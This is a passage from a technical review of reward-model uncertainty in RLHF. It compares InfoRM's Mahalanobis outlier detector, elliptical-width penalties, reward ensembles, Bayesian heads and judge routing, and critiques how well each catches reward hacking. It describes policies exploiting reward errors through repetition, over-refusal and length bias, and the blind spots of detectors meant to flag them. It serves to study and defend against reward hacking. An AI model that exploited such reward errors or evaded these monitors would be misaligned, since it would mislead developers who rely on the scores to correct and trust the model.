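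InfoRM is about as accurate as a standard reward model on preference pairs like the training data. On RewardBench, a public benchmark with other kinds of pairs, InfoRM reached 68.7% accuracy and the standard model reached 64.9% when both started from Llama2-7B. With Qwen2.5-7B, they reached 78.5% and 77.3%.

The bottleneck also makes distances easier to work with. The KL term pulls the latent vectors towards a distribution centred on zero with similar spread in every direction. Estimating the shape of that distribution also takes far fewer responses in 128 dimensions than in the 4,096 of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

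### What GPT-4's label captures

Miao and colleagues fine-tuned four language models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) on ShareGPT conversations and trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. After running PPO, they collected responses to prompts from fifteen datasets. GPT-4 was given one prompt and one response at a time and answered "yes" if the response repeated itself severely, refused an ordinary request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question.

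For *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), the same group had two expert annotators check GPT-4's hacking labels on dialogue responses, and they agreed with 97.5% of them. The annotators used the same descriptions of hacking as GPT-4, so this agreement shows that GPT-4 applies the definition much as people do, but not that the definition identifies reward errors. Agreement can also be high because one label is rare: if 5% of responses were hacked, a judge that always answered "no" would be right 95% of the time. The group thought hacking in summaries was too hard to describe to GPT-4, so it labelled those responses using InfoRM's latent space, and the labels matched the annotators' 95% of the time. These labels can't be used to test a latent distance because they are based on one.

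GPT-4's hacking labels do not always match reward model errors. If the policy writes a rambling answer and the reward model gives it a suitably low score, GPT-4 marks the answer as hacked although the reward error is close to zero. If the policy writes a fluent answer with a false central claim and the reward model scores it highly, the error is large but none of the three criteria applies. The labels therefore catch gross failures but miss subtle ones. Gross failures are also the easiest for a distance measure to detect, since a page of repeated sentences or a refusal of a harmless question would look unusual in almost any representation.

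The conference version of the work, *InfoRM* (2024), includes simulated runs with a gold reward model, but its tests of the outlier detector use GPT-4's labels instead of the gold reward.

### From a distance to a severity score

The distance is measured from the SFT policy's responses. With m for the mean of their latent vectors and Σ for the covariance matrix, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a response with latent vector h is

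D² = (h − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m)

If the SFT vectors are normally distributed in d dimensions, D² for a new SFT response follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. For each response, Miao and colleagues compute a p-value, the probability of a D² at least as large as the one observed under this distribution, and flag the response if the p-value is below 0.01. Their severity score, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), is the share of responses flagged.

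In 128 dimensions, the average D² is 128 and the threshold is about 168. A typical SFT response has a D of 11.3 and the threshold is 13.0, so the test flags a response only 15% farther out than usual. If the trained policy's responses kept the same mean but varied 15% more in every direction, the test would flag about half of them. MOP is therefore very sensitive to any kind of drift, including drift unrelated to reward error.

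Calibration also depends on how many SFT responses are used to estimate Σ. With 500 responses in 128 dimensions, errors in the estimated covariance would raise the average D² of a new SFT response to about 173, already above the threshold. MOP stayed low early in training in the published runs, so their calibration can't have been this bad, but anyone reusing the procedure should first check that it flags about 1% of fresh SFT responses.

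Miao and colleagues describe two further steps in footnotes. First, because real latent vectors are only roughly normal, they drop the SFT responses that lie outside a high-probability ellipsoid before the test. This filter would change very little if the vectors were truly normal. If the SFT policy sometimes writes legitimate but unusual responses, the filter removes them from the reference set, and similar responses from the trained policy are then more likely to be flagged. Second, they apply a locality-preserving mapping, which keeps neighbouring points close together. They say it makes hacked responses easier to distinguish as outliers. This is a sensible engineering choice, but it means that the separation in the latent space was partly a design goal, and the plain Mahalanobis distance might separate the responses less well.

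In histograms for all 60 combinations of language model and dataset, hacked responses lie at much larger distances than normal ones. For Llama2-7B on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the group also tried Euclidean and cosine distance. Hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily in Euclidean distance, and nearly all responses had a cosine distance close to zero. Only the Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups. This supports weighting each direction by its variance, as the elliptical width does. For example, if the SFT responses have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, a response 6 units from the mean on the narrow axis is closer in Euclidean distance than an ordinary response 10 units out on the wide axis. But its Mahalanobis distance is 6, compared with 1 for the ordinary response.

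The appendix on MOP's reliability has curves for Llama2-7B on fifteen datasets but no AUROC, rank correlation or false-alarm rate. MOP rises sharply when outliers appear in the latent space, which is expected because it counts outliers. Better evidence comes from using MOP to make training decisions. It climbed late in training when β was below 0.1 and stayed low at 0.1 and above, and GPT-4 also preferred the policies trained at 0.1. Stopping PPO early based on MOP substantially improved a policy trained against an ordinary reward model, which then beat one trained with a KL penalty. These results suggest that MOP is a useful alarm for a whole run, but they are weaker evidence that it can flag single responses. The early-stopping comparison also lacks a run stopped after a fixed number of steps.

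The conference version used a different alarm, which clustered the trained policy's latent vectors and measured each cluster's distance to the nearest SFT response. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, the alarm's value jumped between steps 600 and 700 when the policy trained against an ordinary reward model. The group listed the alarm's delay and its need for extra responses to test prompts among the limitations of *InfoRM*.

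### A penalty on the distance

Miao and colleagues also subtract γ × D from the reward during PPO, which they call IBL (information bottleneck latent) regularization. They recommend γ = 0.1. Unlike AdvPO's penalty, this one applies to each response separately. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies with InfoRM policies trained either without a penalty or with a KL penalty. The table gives the distance penalty's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

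| Language model | Helpfulness prompts, against no penalty | Helpfulness prompts, against KL penalty | Harmlessness prompts, against no penalty | Harmlessness prompts, against KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | +4.0 | +44.0 | +22.9 | +5.8 |
| Llama3-8B | +5.0 | +45.6 | +25.7 | +6.0 |
| Mistral-7B | +12.1 | +34.8 | +21.7 | +6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +3.4 | +34.2 | +15.2 | +4.1 |

All sixteen margins are positive, which is good evidence for the method but weaker evidence that the distance measures error. InfoRM alone had reportedly already removed the visible hacking on helpfulness prompts, while some remained on harmlessness prompts. The distance penalty helped most on the harmlessness prompts, but the KL penalty did nearly as well there. On helpfulness prompts, where there was little hacking left to prevent, the large margins over KL mean that the KL penalty held the policy back.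 So the distance penalty seems to restrain the policy with less harm to its performance than the KL penalty, but it is unclear how much the distance's ranking of individual responses contributed.

### Outliers in an ordinary reward model

Miao and colleagues repeated the latent-space plot with a standard reward model with no bottleneck. Its embeddings were more scattered than InfoRM's, and outliers often did not correspond to responses that GPT-4 had marked as hacked. They conclude that the link between hacking and outliers is specific to InfoRM's latent space, and that their penalty and MOP should be used only there. The 2024 conference version reached the same conclusion and described the correlation in other reward models as weak.

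The 60 histograms cannot count as evidence for the elliptical width, because InfoRM itself reports that the result does not carry over to the last-layer embeddings of ordinary reward models, which the width uses.

The finding is much weaker evidence that such distances fail, because it rests on a visual comparison using t-SNE. t-SNE arranges high-dimensional points on a page so that close neighbours stay close, but it does not faithfully preserve long distances or the spread of clusters. A point that looks isolated on the page therefore need not have a large Mahalanobis distance, and Miao and colleagues published no Mahalanobis histogram for the standard model. t-SNE also normally works from Euclidean distances, which in their own comparison separated hacked responses poorly even in InfoRM's latent space. Hacked responses in the standard model could therefore be separated along low-variance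 directions without the plot showing it.

The histogram may be missing for a practical reason. A covariance matrix for 4,096-dimensional embeddings can't be inverted if it is estimated from fewer than about 4,100 responses, so the test would have needed many more SFT responses or a term like the λI in the elliptical width. InfoRM avoids the problem because it uses only 128 dimensions.

Some outliers in the regions that the group highlights are false alarms, because GPT-4 did not mark them as hacked. Some of these may be responses that the reward model overrated for reasons outside the three criteria. Others are probably good but unusual answers, and a per-response penalty would discourage the policy from writing them. A hacked response with an ordinary embedding would be a worse failure for a warning signal, and the group's description does not establish how common such responses were.

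It is also unclear which reward model trained the policy in the plot. If it was the standard one, InfoRM had the easier task, because PPO had optimized only against the standard model.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) is also consistent with the negative finding. It examines policies trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to preference pairs without reinforcement learning. DPO's parameter β sets how strongly the policy is held to its starting model. As β rose, responses moved closer to the centre of the training data in an ordinary reward model's second-to-last layer, while disagreement within a reward ensemble increased. Spearman's ρ across the β levels was −1.00 for the distance and +1.00 for the disagreement.

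A distance that falls while uncertainty rises would be a poor warning sign, but this distance is quite different from the elliptical width. It is a cosine distance, so it ignores the length of an embedding and the variance along each direction, and its centre comes from a sample of only about √N of the N training examples. A correlation of exactly 1 means only that the two measures ranked the levels of β in the same order, and such an experiment can have few levels. With four levels, a random order would match perfectly one time in 24.

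### Why centring changes the answer

Both the Mahalanobis distance and the elliptical width have the form √(vᵀA⁻¹v), but Miao and colleagues subtract the mean of the reference responses before computing v and A, while Zhang and colleagues do not. If we ignore λ, Zhang and colleagues' matrix M divided by the number of responses is Σ + mmᵀ, where m is the mean embedding. The mmᵀ term makes the mean direction look extremely well covered.

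Suppose that the mean has a squared Mahalanobis length of 100, that is, mᵀΣ⁻¹m = 100. A standard formula for inverting a matrix after adding an outer product gives, for an embedding c × m,

uncentred squared distance = c² × ( 100 − 100²/101 ) = 0.99 c²

centred squared distance = 100 (c − 1)²

| Embedding | Centred squared distance | Uncentred squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| The mean, m | 0 | 0.99 |
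| Twice the mean, 2m | 100 | 3.96 |
| Zero | 100 | 0 |
| The mean plus a step of length 10 in an unrelated direction | 100 | 100.99 |

Doubling the embedding along the mean raises the centred squared distance from 0 to 100, but the uncentred one only from 0.99 to 3.96. Real embeddings also vary in the other directions, so in 128 dimensions a typical response has a squared distance of about 128 under either definition. Doubling its mean component raises the centred distance to 228, well above the threshold of 168, but the uncentred distance only to 131, which is within ordinary variation. An embedding of zero has the smallest possible uncentred distance, even though it is unlike any training example.

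The last row shows that centring makes almost no difference when the policy drifts in a direction unrelated to the mean. How much centring matters therefore depends on the direction in which the embeddings drift, which neither group reports. Centring could easily matter in ordinary reward models, whose embeddings often share a large component. In InfoRM, the KL term keeps the mean near zero, so the two definitions nearly agree.

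Centring also brings the distance closer to what the preference labels can support. If the chosen and rejected responses were independent draws from one distribution, their means would cancel and the average outer product of their difference would be 2Σ. The difference matrix D from the confidence-bound analysis, which contains only what annotators compared, would then be proportional to the centred covariance Σ.

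Miao and colleagues use a version of this argument to show that their penalty is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, in which the policy trains against the worst plausible reward. Three of its steps are doubtful:

- It treats the two responses in a pair as independent, but they share a prompt. In a direction where 90% of the variance lies between prompts, the differences contain a tenth of the information that the argument assumes, so the squared distance is ten times too small.

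- It assumes that the preference data come from the SFT policy. In their experiments the preference pairs are Anthropic's, while the SFT policies learned from ShareGPT conversations. An SFT response can therefore be close to the SFT mean and still be unfamiliar to the reward model.

- It moves the search for the worst reward head inside the average over responses as if this changed nothing, although the result is harsher than AdvPO's single worst head. The argument also needs a linear reward head, and InfoRM's scoring network is not linear.

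The penalty may still work well, as the win rates suggest, but the argument doesn't show that distance from the SFT policy measures the reward model's uncertainty.

### Setting the two studies side by side

In ordinary reward models, Zhang and colleagues found that the width rose almost in step with the reward error, but Miao and colleagues found that outliers did not reliably indicate hacking. The studies differ in several ways.

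| | AdvPO experiments | InfoRM experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | last layer of an ordinary reward model | bottleneck layer, with one plot for an ordinary model |
| Reference data | responses in the preference pairs | SFT policy's responses |
| Centring | none | on the SFT mean |
| Unit of analysis | almost certainly batch averages | single responses |
| Sign of error | gap between proxy and gold reward | GPT-4's label |

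The unit of analysis alone could explain the disagreement, since batch averages can rise together even if the width cannot tell a hacked response from a normal one. Both results would then be correct, and the width in an ordinary reward model could be used as an alarm for a run but not as a penalty on single responses.

The error labels might have a similar effect. Comparison with a gold reward reveals any overestimate, even a modest one on a fluent response, whereas GPT-4 flags only conspicuous failures. An outlier from an ordinary model that GPT-4 labels normal could therefore have a real reward error. Relabelling the outliers with a gold reward model would show how many of the apparent false alarms are real reward errors.

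Centring probably explains less of the conflict than its effect on the numbers suggests. For the same reference data, the uncentred squared distance can exceed the centred one by at most 1. It equals the smallest value, over all multiples a, of a² plus the squared distance from e to a × m, and a = 1 gives the centred distance plus 1. Any large rise in the uncentred width therefore means a rise in the centred distance too, so centring would not have hidden the drift that Zhang and colleagues detected. Centring can produce extra outliers, though. A t-SNE plot depends only on distances between points, so, like a centred distance, it doesn't change when every point shifts by the same amount. It can therefore show a response as an outlier when the response has moved along the mean direction and its uncentred width has hardly changed. Some of the outliers in the standard model's plot could be of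 this kind, and the elliptical width would not have flagged those.

The choice of reference data matters most when the SFT policy's responses are far from the preference data. The distance from SFT responses starts low by construction. The width computed from preference pairs can start high if the SFT policy's responses are unlike those the annotators saw, and it can fall if training makes them more similar. This width rose in the AdvPO runs, so the policy probably moved away from the preference data as it drifted from its starting point. That might not happen with ShareGPT-trained policies and Anthropic's preference pairs.

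Neither group computed the other's quantity on its own responses, although it would have taken little work. Zhang and colleagues already had the embeddings they needed for a centred distance. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4's labels and a standard reward model, and could have used them to report an AUROC for the elliptical width instead of a t-SNE plot.

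## Comparisons with ensembles and Bayesian reward heads

The elliptical width measures uncertainty in the reward head's weights and holds the embedding fixed. Other estimators vary the whole training run, the lower layers or the reward itself. An estimator can only flag errors that come from what it varies, so the best one under drift depends on what causes the errors.

### Reward ensembles

Each member of an ensemble starts from its own random seed and sometimes trains on its own resample of the preference pairs. If developers fine-tune every member in full, the members also have different embeddings, so their disagreement, unlike the width, can reveal errors in the embedding.

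Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles with a simulated gold reward, following Gao and colleagues. They optimized against conservative scores, either the lowest member score or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If five members score a response 3.0, 3.2, 2.9, 3.1 and 0.8, the mean is 2.6, the lowest score is 0.8, and the mean minus half the variance is 2.2. Both conservative scores nearly eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling and reduced it under PPO. As with width penalties, a better policy is only weak evidence that ensemble disagreement ranks errors well.

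*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds an ensemble that needs fewer resources than several full reward models. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained network and trains small matrices, called adapters, added to its layers. The ensemble members share the frozen network and differ only in their adapters. Because adapters trained on the same data tend to be similar, the training loss includes a term that pushes them apart.

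Sharing everything except the head takes even less compute. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward heads on one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Adding a constant to a head's scores doesn't change any of its comparisons, but these heads differed by more than constant offsets, even though they were trained on the same data.

An ensemble of linear heads on a shared embedding detects much the same errors as the width. The preference loss is convex in the head's weights, so after long training the heads nearly agree in directions that the preference pairs cover well. In a direction with no data, the gradient is zero and each head keeps its random starting weight. The heads therefore disagree most where the width computed from embedding differences is also large, and the spread of the starting weights plays the role of 1/√λ.

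### Laplace approximations and Bayesian linear heads

The Bayesian version of the width starts from a Gaussian prior on the head, with mean zero and variance 1/λ for each weight. With zᵢ for the embedding difference in pair i, the negative log posterior is

Σ −log σ(φᵀzᵢ) + (λ/2) ‖φ‖²

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the fitted head φ̂. Its covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, which is

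H = λI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ, where pᵢ = σ(φ̂ᵀzᵢ)

For a new embedding difference v, the variance of the predicted score difference is vᵀH⁻¹v. This is the squared elliptical width computed from the difference matrix D, with each pair weighted by the sigmoid's slope, p(1 − p), as in the earlier likelihood argument.

The Laplace approximation gives a weight of 0.25 to a pair that the model predicts at 50% and about 0.01 to one that it predicts at 99%. Suppose λ = 1 and the data contain 100 pairs in each of two directions, all with feature differences of length 1. The model predicts the pairs in the first direction at 50% and those in the second at 99%. The elliptical width is 0.10 in both directions, but the Laplace standard deviation is 0.20 in the first and 0.71 in the second. It is larger in the second because we can infer from near-unanimous labels that the reward head's coefficient in that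 direction is large, but not how large.

This could matter a lot under drift, since the policy moves towards responses that the head scores highly. If the preference pairs already made the head confident in that direction, the unweighted width there is small and the Laplace standard deviation is larger. The weights also add almost no compute when the reward model stays fixed during policy training. *RewardUQ* leaves them out because in active learning, where new labels keep arriving, every update of the head would require recomputing the whole sum.

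*RewardUQ* uses the same λ in its formulas for the training loss, which averages over pairs, and for H, which sums over them. With about 62,000 pairs, the penalty in the training loss corresponds to a prior term of 62,000λ in H. In a direction with no data, the printed formula therefore gives a standard deviation about 250 times larger than the one that matches the training loss.

Bayesian last layers have a longer history in bandit problems. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) compared many approximate Bayesian methods for guiding exploration. Bayesian linear regression on a network's last layer did well, while several methods that had worked in supervised learning did poorly. However, these results come from a setting where new rewards keep correcting the estimates.

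*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the Laplace approximation after training to a head of about 512 parameters on a frozen language model. It uses the resulting uncertainty estimates to choose which comparisons to show to people, not to monitor or limit policy drift.

A Laplace approximation can also cover lower layers. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies it to the LoRA adapter weights and treats the reward as linear in those weights near the trained values. The variance is again a quadratic form, but in the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights instead of the embedding. It can therefore reflect uncertainty in how the adapter computes the embedding, though it requires a gradient calculation for each response. According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward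 Models* (2026), this approach reduced overoptimization in best-of-n sampling.

### Reward models that output a distribution

Some reward models predict a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single score. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the network two outputs, a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The probability that one response is preferred to another is the sigmoid of their score difference, averaged over the resulting Gaussian for that difference.

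The standard deviation s describes the spread of the reward for a given response, while the elliptical width reflects a shortage of data. More comparisons shrink the width but leave s unchanged if the labels really are inconsistent. Preferences also identify s only loosely, because a score difference with mean 3 and standard deviation 3 gives a preference probability of about 80%, as does a difference of 1.4 with no spread.

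Sun and colleagues do not use s directly as the uncertainty. They average the overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of many other responses, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation s and means a distance Δ apart, the coefficient is

exp( −Δ² / (8s²) )

It equals 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they separate. With s = 1, it is 0.61 at a distance of 2 and 0.14 at a distance of 4.

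Penalizing this measure can make reward hacking worse. A response with a spuriously high mean counts as certain because its reward distribution overlaps little with those of the other responses. With the penalty multiplier of 10 that Sun and colleagues used, a response at the typical mean loses 10 points, while one that is 4 points higher loses only 1.4, so the penalty widens the lead from 4 points to 12.6. The elliptical width would grow if the overrated response also had an unusual embedding.

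Sun and colleagues' tests of the uncertainty have the same problem. They flipped a share of the training labels, and the model's uncertainty rose until half the labels were flipped, then fell. At 50% the labels carry no information, so training on them doesn't push the means of different responses apart, and the overlap is high whatever s is. Sun and colleagues criticize a five-member ensemble because its disagreement did not follow this pattern, but ensemble disagreement measures a shortage of data, so there is no particular reason to expect it to.

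They also found higher uncertainty on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese datasets than on ordinary chat, while the ensemble's disagreement barely changed. They did not check whether the reward model made more errors on those datasets.

Sun and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with those of GPT-4o. The win rate peaked at 54.7% with their model (step 960), 50.3% with the best ensemble score (step 896) and 49.1% with an ordinary reward model (step 640). These results suggest that the penalty is useful, but the run had no gold reward, so they don't show whether the flagged responses had larger errors.

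Quantile regression avoids the Gaussian assumption. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proposes a reward model that outputs several quantiles, with the median as the score and the distance between an upper and a lower quantile as the uncertainty. The paper fits the quantiles to numeric rewards instead of pairs, then uses a held-out set to determine how many quantile intervals are needed for the desired coverage.

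The paper illustrates the need to down-weight uncertain responses with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A wordy response scores 20, a concise one scores 8, and the group mean is 9. After GRPO's standardization, the wordy response has an advantage of +1.66 and the concise one −0.15. Down-weighting helps only if the wordy response has a wide interval, and it need not have one. The network computes its quantiles from the same embedding as its median, and the training loss doesn't force the quantiles apart on responses far from the training data. The proof that interval lengths reflect each response's reliability also assumes that test responses come from the training distribution.

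### Sending uncertain comparisons to a judge

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025, NeurIPS) use a quantity related to the weighted width to decide which comparisons to send to a strong LLM judge. Their 8-billion-parameter model reads a prompt with two responses and predicts the score difference directly. This avoids the arbitrary zero point of single scores, which they regard as a basic obstacle to measuring uncertainty in ordinary reward models.

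The model passes its final hidden state through 4,096 fixed random cosine functions to get a feature vector f, then applies a linear head. After training, one more pass over the data builds a matrix with the same p(1 − p) weights as H:

S = τI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) fᵢfᵢᵀ, with uncertainty u = √( 1 + 10 fᵀS⁻¹f )

A spectral-normalized Gaussian process uses f instead of embedding differences in the matrix, and the smallest possible u is 1. Because the cosine functions are bounded, u does not grow with the length of the hidden state as the elliptical width does. The method also limits how much the last layer can stretch distances between inputs. It needs only one model and one forward pass per pair.

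Xu, Lu and colleagues trained on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2 and tested on RewardBench and RM-Bench. They sorted the benchmark pairs by uncertainty, and accuracy fell as uncertainty rose on both, with p-values below 10⁻²⁹ and 10⁻¹³⁶. The p-values are so small largely because the benchmarks contain 2,985 and 11,943 pairs. If the correlations are over single pairs, these p-values imply a Spearman correlation of only about −0.2 on each benchmark, which corresponds to an AUROC for detecting wrongly ranked pairs of about 0.68 on RewardBench and 0.64 on RM-Bench. The uncertainty is informative, but it would miss many errors.

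Within the training distribution, the reported results show only that uncertainty is lower than on the benchmarks. They don't break accuracy down by uncertainty. The model was also more accurate on RewardBench (87%) than on HelpSteer2 validation pairs (79%), even though its average uncertainty was higher on RewardBench. This is probably because people often disagree about HelpSteer2 pairs, while RewardBench pairs usually have a clear winner. An uncertainty estimate based on distance from the training data can't capture difficulty that comes from such disagreement.

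When u exceeds a threshold, the comparison goes to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out an analysis before its verdict. As a control, Xu, Lu and colleagues sent it the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Benchmark and share sent to the judge | Reward model alone | Random pairs sent | Most uncertain pairs sent | Judge on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 9.2% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 89.2% | 92.3% |
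| RewardBench, 24.1% | 87.3% | 88.2% | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench, 10.7% | 68.0% | 70.0% | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| RM-Bench, 26.7% | 68.0% | 73.5% | 76.6% | 88.1% |

The random control makes this better evidence than a policy's win rate, but it doesn't show how well the uncertainty separates pairs within a subject. The gains were largest in mathematics, coding and reasoning, where the reward model is weak and the judge is strong, so the uncertainty may partly reflect the subject. The judge also took longer on the uncertain pairs. With 24.1% of RewardBench pairs sent to the judge, the evaluation took 540 seconds when pairs were chosen by uncertainty and 361 when they were chosen at random, compared with 107 without a judge.

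The policy-training experiment is less conclusive. With about 7 to 18% of comparisons sent to the judge, policies trained with uncertainty routing won 28.9 to 29.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended prompts. Policies trained with random routing won 26.5 to 28.5%, and those trained with no routing won 28.1%. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly two points.

This experiment also shows that benchmark shift can differ greatly from policy drift. A threshold of 1.30 flagged 42.5% of RewardBench pairs and 44.1% of RM-Bench pairs, but only 9.0% of the comparisons during policy training. Either the policy's responses stayed much closer to the preference data, which is plausible after one epoch with a KL penalty, or the estimate did not detect the drift. The benchmark results are therefore weak evidence of how well u would rank errors after strong optimization.

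### Model uncertainty and policy uncertainty

Drift can cause another kind of error in process reward models, which score partial solutions by their chance of success. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, from October 2026, splits the error in two. Let π₁ be the policy whose attempts supplied the training labels, π₂ the policy now in use, and q(π) the true success probability of policy π. Then

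prediction − q(π₂) = [ prediction − q(π₁) ] + [ q(π₁) − q(π₂) ]

The first bracket is model uncertainty, and the second is policy uncertainty. The first was measured by attaching a small multilayer network (MLP) to the final layer of InternVL3-8B, a vision-language model, and training it on step-by-step solutions to visual problems. The errors were spread around zero on held-out problems from a dataset used in training, but were substantially larger on Geometry3K, which was excluded from training.

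To measure policy uncertainty, they had a weaker 2-billion-parameter model finish each partial solution 16 times. The overestimates described earlier come from this test and were larger on MathVision, the unfamiliar dataset. Both the problems and the policy change on MathVision, so the larger bias combines the two kinds of error. With 16 attempts, the measured success rate also has a standard deviation of up to 0.125, which accounts for some of the spread.

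The elliptical width could in principle detect model uncertainty, but it cannot detect policy uncertainty. Suppose the strong policy completes a partial solution 90% of the time and the weak one 40%. A model trained perfectly on the strong policy predicts 0.9, which is wrong by 0.5 for the weak policy. The embedding is the same for both policies, so the width is too, however much training data surrounds it. Ordinary reward models do not have this problem, because the quality of a finished response does not depend on which policy wrote it.

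The proposed remedy is an ensemble of heads on a shared network. A second network gives more weight to the members likely to be accurate on each input, and a further step shifts weight towards the members with low scores. Across four benchmarks, the average gap between predicted and observed success rates, measured in bins of similar predictions, fell from 0.257 to 0.186. Choosing the best of 16 answers with the new scores raised accuracy from 55.0% to 56.5%. Shifting weight cannot lower the prediction below the lowest member's score, so if every member predicts about 0.9, it cannot correct the weak policy's error of 0.5. The study compares the distribution of errors between datasets but does not test whether individual errors are larger where the heads disagree more.

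### Several estimators on the same base models

*RewardUQ* compares four estimators with the same base models and preference data. Two are ensembles, one of 20 small MLP heads on a frozen language model and the other of eight LoRA adapters. The third is the Bayesian linear head with the unweighted difference matrix. The fourth, Monte Carlo dropout, randomly switches off coordinates of the final embedding and measures how much the score varies over 20 draws. With a linear head and dropout rate q, that variance would be q/(1 − q) × Σ φⱼ²eⱼ², which has no term for the amount of data. Dropout could therefore assign more uncertainty to a well-tested direction with a large weight than to an untested one with a small weight.

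The main metric counts a ranking as confident if the uncertainty intervals of the two responses do not overlap. With T correct and F wrong rankings, of which CT and CF are confident, the score is

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

This score rewards accuracy as well as good uncertainty. If half of the correct rankings and a tenth of the wrong ones are confident, a model with 80% accuracy scores 0.42 and one with 60% accuracy scores 0.36, although their uncertainty separates right from wrong equally well. The intervals also use fixed multipliers, 0.5 for the Bayesian head and 2 for the MLP ensemble and dropout, and different multipliers could change the order of the methods.

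The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings, but it trailed the MLP ensemble when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of head. The two methods with frozen embeddings did well when the language model had already been fine-tuned as a reward model, but fell behind LoRA ensembles and dropout when it had not. This suggests that embedding quality may matter more for the elliptical width than the choice between a Bayesian head and an ensemble of heads.

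These comparisons differ in what they call drift and in how they measure error.

| Estimator | Shift between training and test | Error measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptical width and three-model ensembles (Zhang and colleagues) | PPO without a KL penalty | Gap between mean proxy and gold reward | Width followed the gap at least as closely as the best ensemble |
| Four estimators (*RewardUQ*) | Fixed benchmark pairs | Confident right and wrong rankings | Bayesian head best in most settings |
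| Gaussian reward and five-model ensemble (Sun and colleagues) | New subjects and languages, then PPO | None for new subjects, judge's win rate for PPO | Peak win rate of 54.7%, against 50.3% for the best ensemble score |
| Gaussian process on pairs (Xu, Lu and colleagues) | Fixed benchmark pairs | Wrong rankings | AUROC of about 0.68 and 0.64, inferred from p-values |
| Process reward model (*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*) | New problems and a weaker policy | Predicted minus observed success rate | Larger errors on new problems, overestimates for the weaker policy |

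Only the first row combines policy training with a gold reward, and it compares averages from single runs. The Bayesian head's good results on benchmark pairs support quadratic forms like the width, but they do not show how any of the four estimators behaves after a policy has been trained to get high scores. The Laplace standard deviation with p(1 − p) weights would be the alternative that takes the least compute to try in a run with policy training and a gold reward, since it needs only the stored embeddings of the preference pairs and the fitted head. Scoring a response would take as much compute as it does for the width.

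## Errors that leave the width small

The elliptical width and the Laplace standard deviation both shrink as preference pairs accumulate in a feature direction, even if many of those pairs are mislabeled. They measure how much data the reward head had to learn from, so a reward error with a cause other than too little data can grow during policy training while both stay small.

### Biased labels in well-covered directions

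Suppose one coordinate of the embedding records a response's length, 10,000 preference pairs differ by 1 along it, and λ = 1. The length entry of the difference matrix D is then 10,001. A policy response that is 5 units longer than its reference and otherwise identical has a width of 5/√10,001, or about 0.05.

Suppose also that length has no effect on quality, but annotators chose the longer response in 60% of those pairs because it looked more thorough. Since σ(0.4) is about 0.6, the head learns a weight of 0.4 on length, and the error on the long response is 0.4 × 5 = 2. The confidence radius would have to be 40 to cover that error, but Zhang and colleagues tried values only up to 3.9. The Laplace standard deviation is 0.10, so the true value is 20 standard deviations from the estimate. With 100,000 pairs labelled in the same way, the width falls to 0.016 but the error is still 2. The single-response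 matrix has the same problem, and it also gives small widths in directions that annotators never compared.

The width does grow with length in this example. The error stays 40 times the width as the response gets longer, so plotting one against the other over a training run would give a straight line. The signal disappears once responses also differ in other respects. If those differences alone give a response a width of 0.2, roughly the typical value calculated earlier for a 4,096-dimensional embedding, five extra units of length raise it to √(0.04 + 0.0025), or 0.206, a 3% rise that no alarm could distinguish from ordinary variation.

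The random label flips in the AdvPO experiments do not test this case, because they weaken every preference without favouring long responses.

Length bias is common in real reward models, and it now goes in both directions. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a verbose version of the correct answer, averaging 184, 171 and 477 words. A model without length bias should prefer the concise and verbose correct answers to the wrong one equally often. All five models failed this test. An older model based on DeBERTa chose the concise correct answer over the wrong one no more often than chance, but usually chose the verbose correct answer over the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, had the opposite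 bias and sometimes scored a wrong answer above a long correct one. Part of that penalty was deserved if making the answers verbose introduced mistakes.

Fein and colleagues also removed much of the bias with one linear correction. They took the difference between the mean last-layer embeddings of verbose and concise correct answers, scaled it to a unit vector p, and subtracted each embedding's component along p:

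e_null = e − (pᵀe) p

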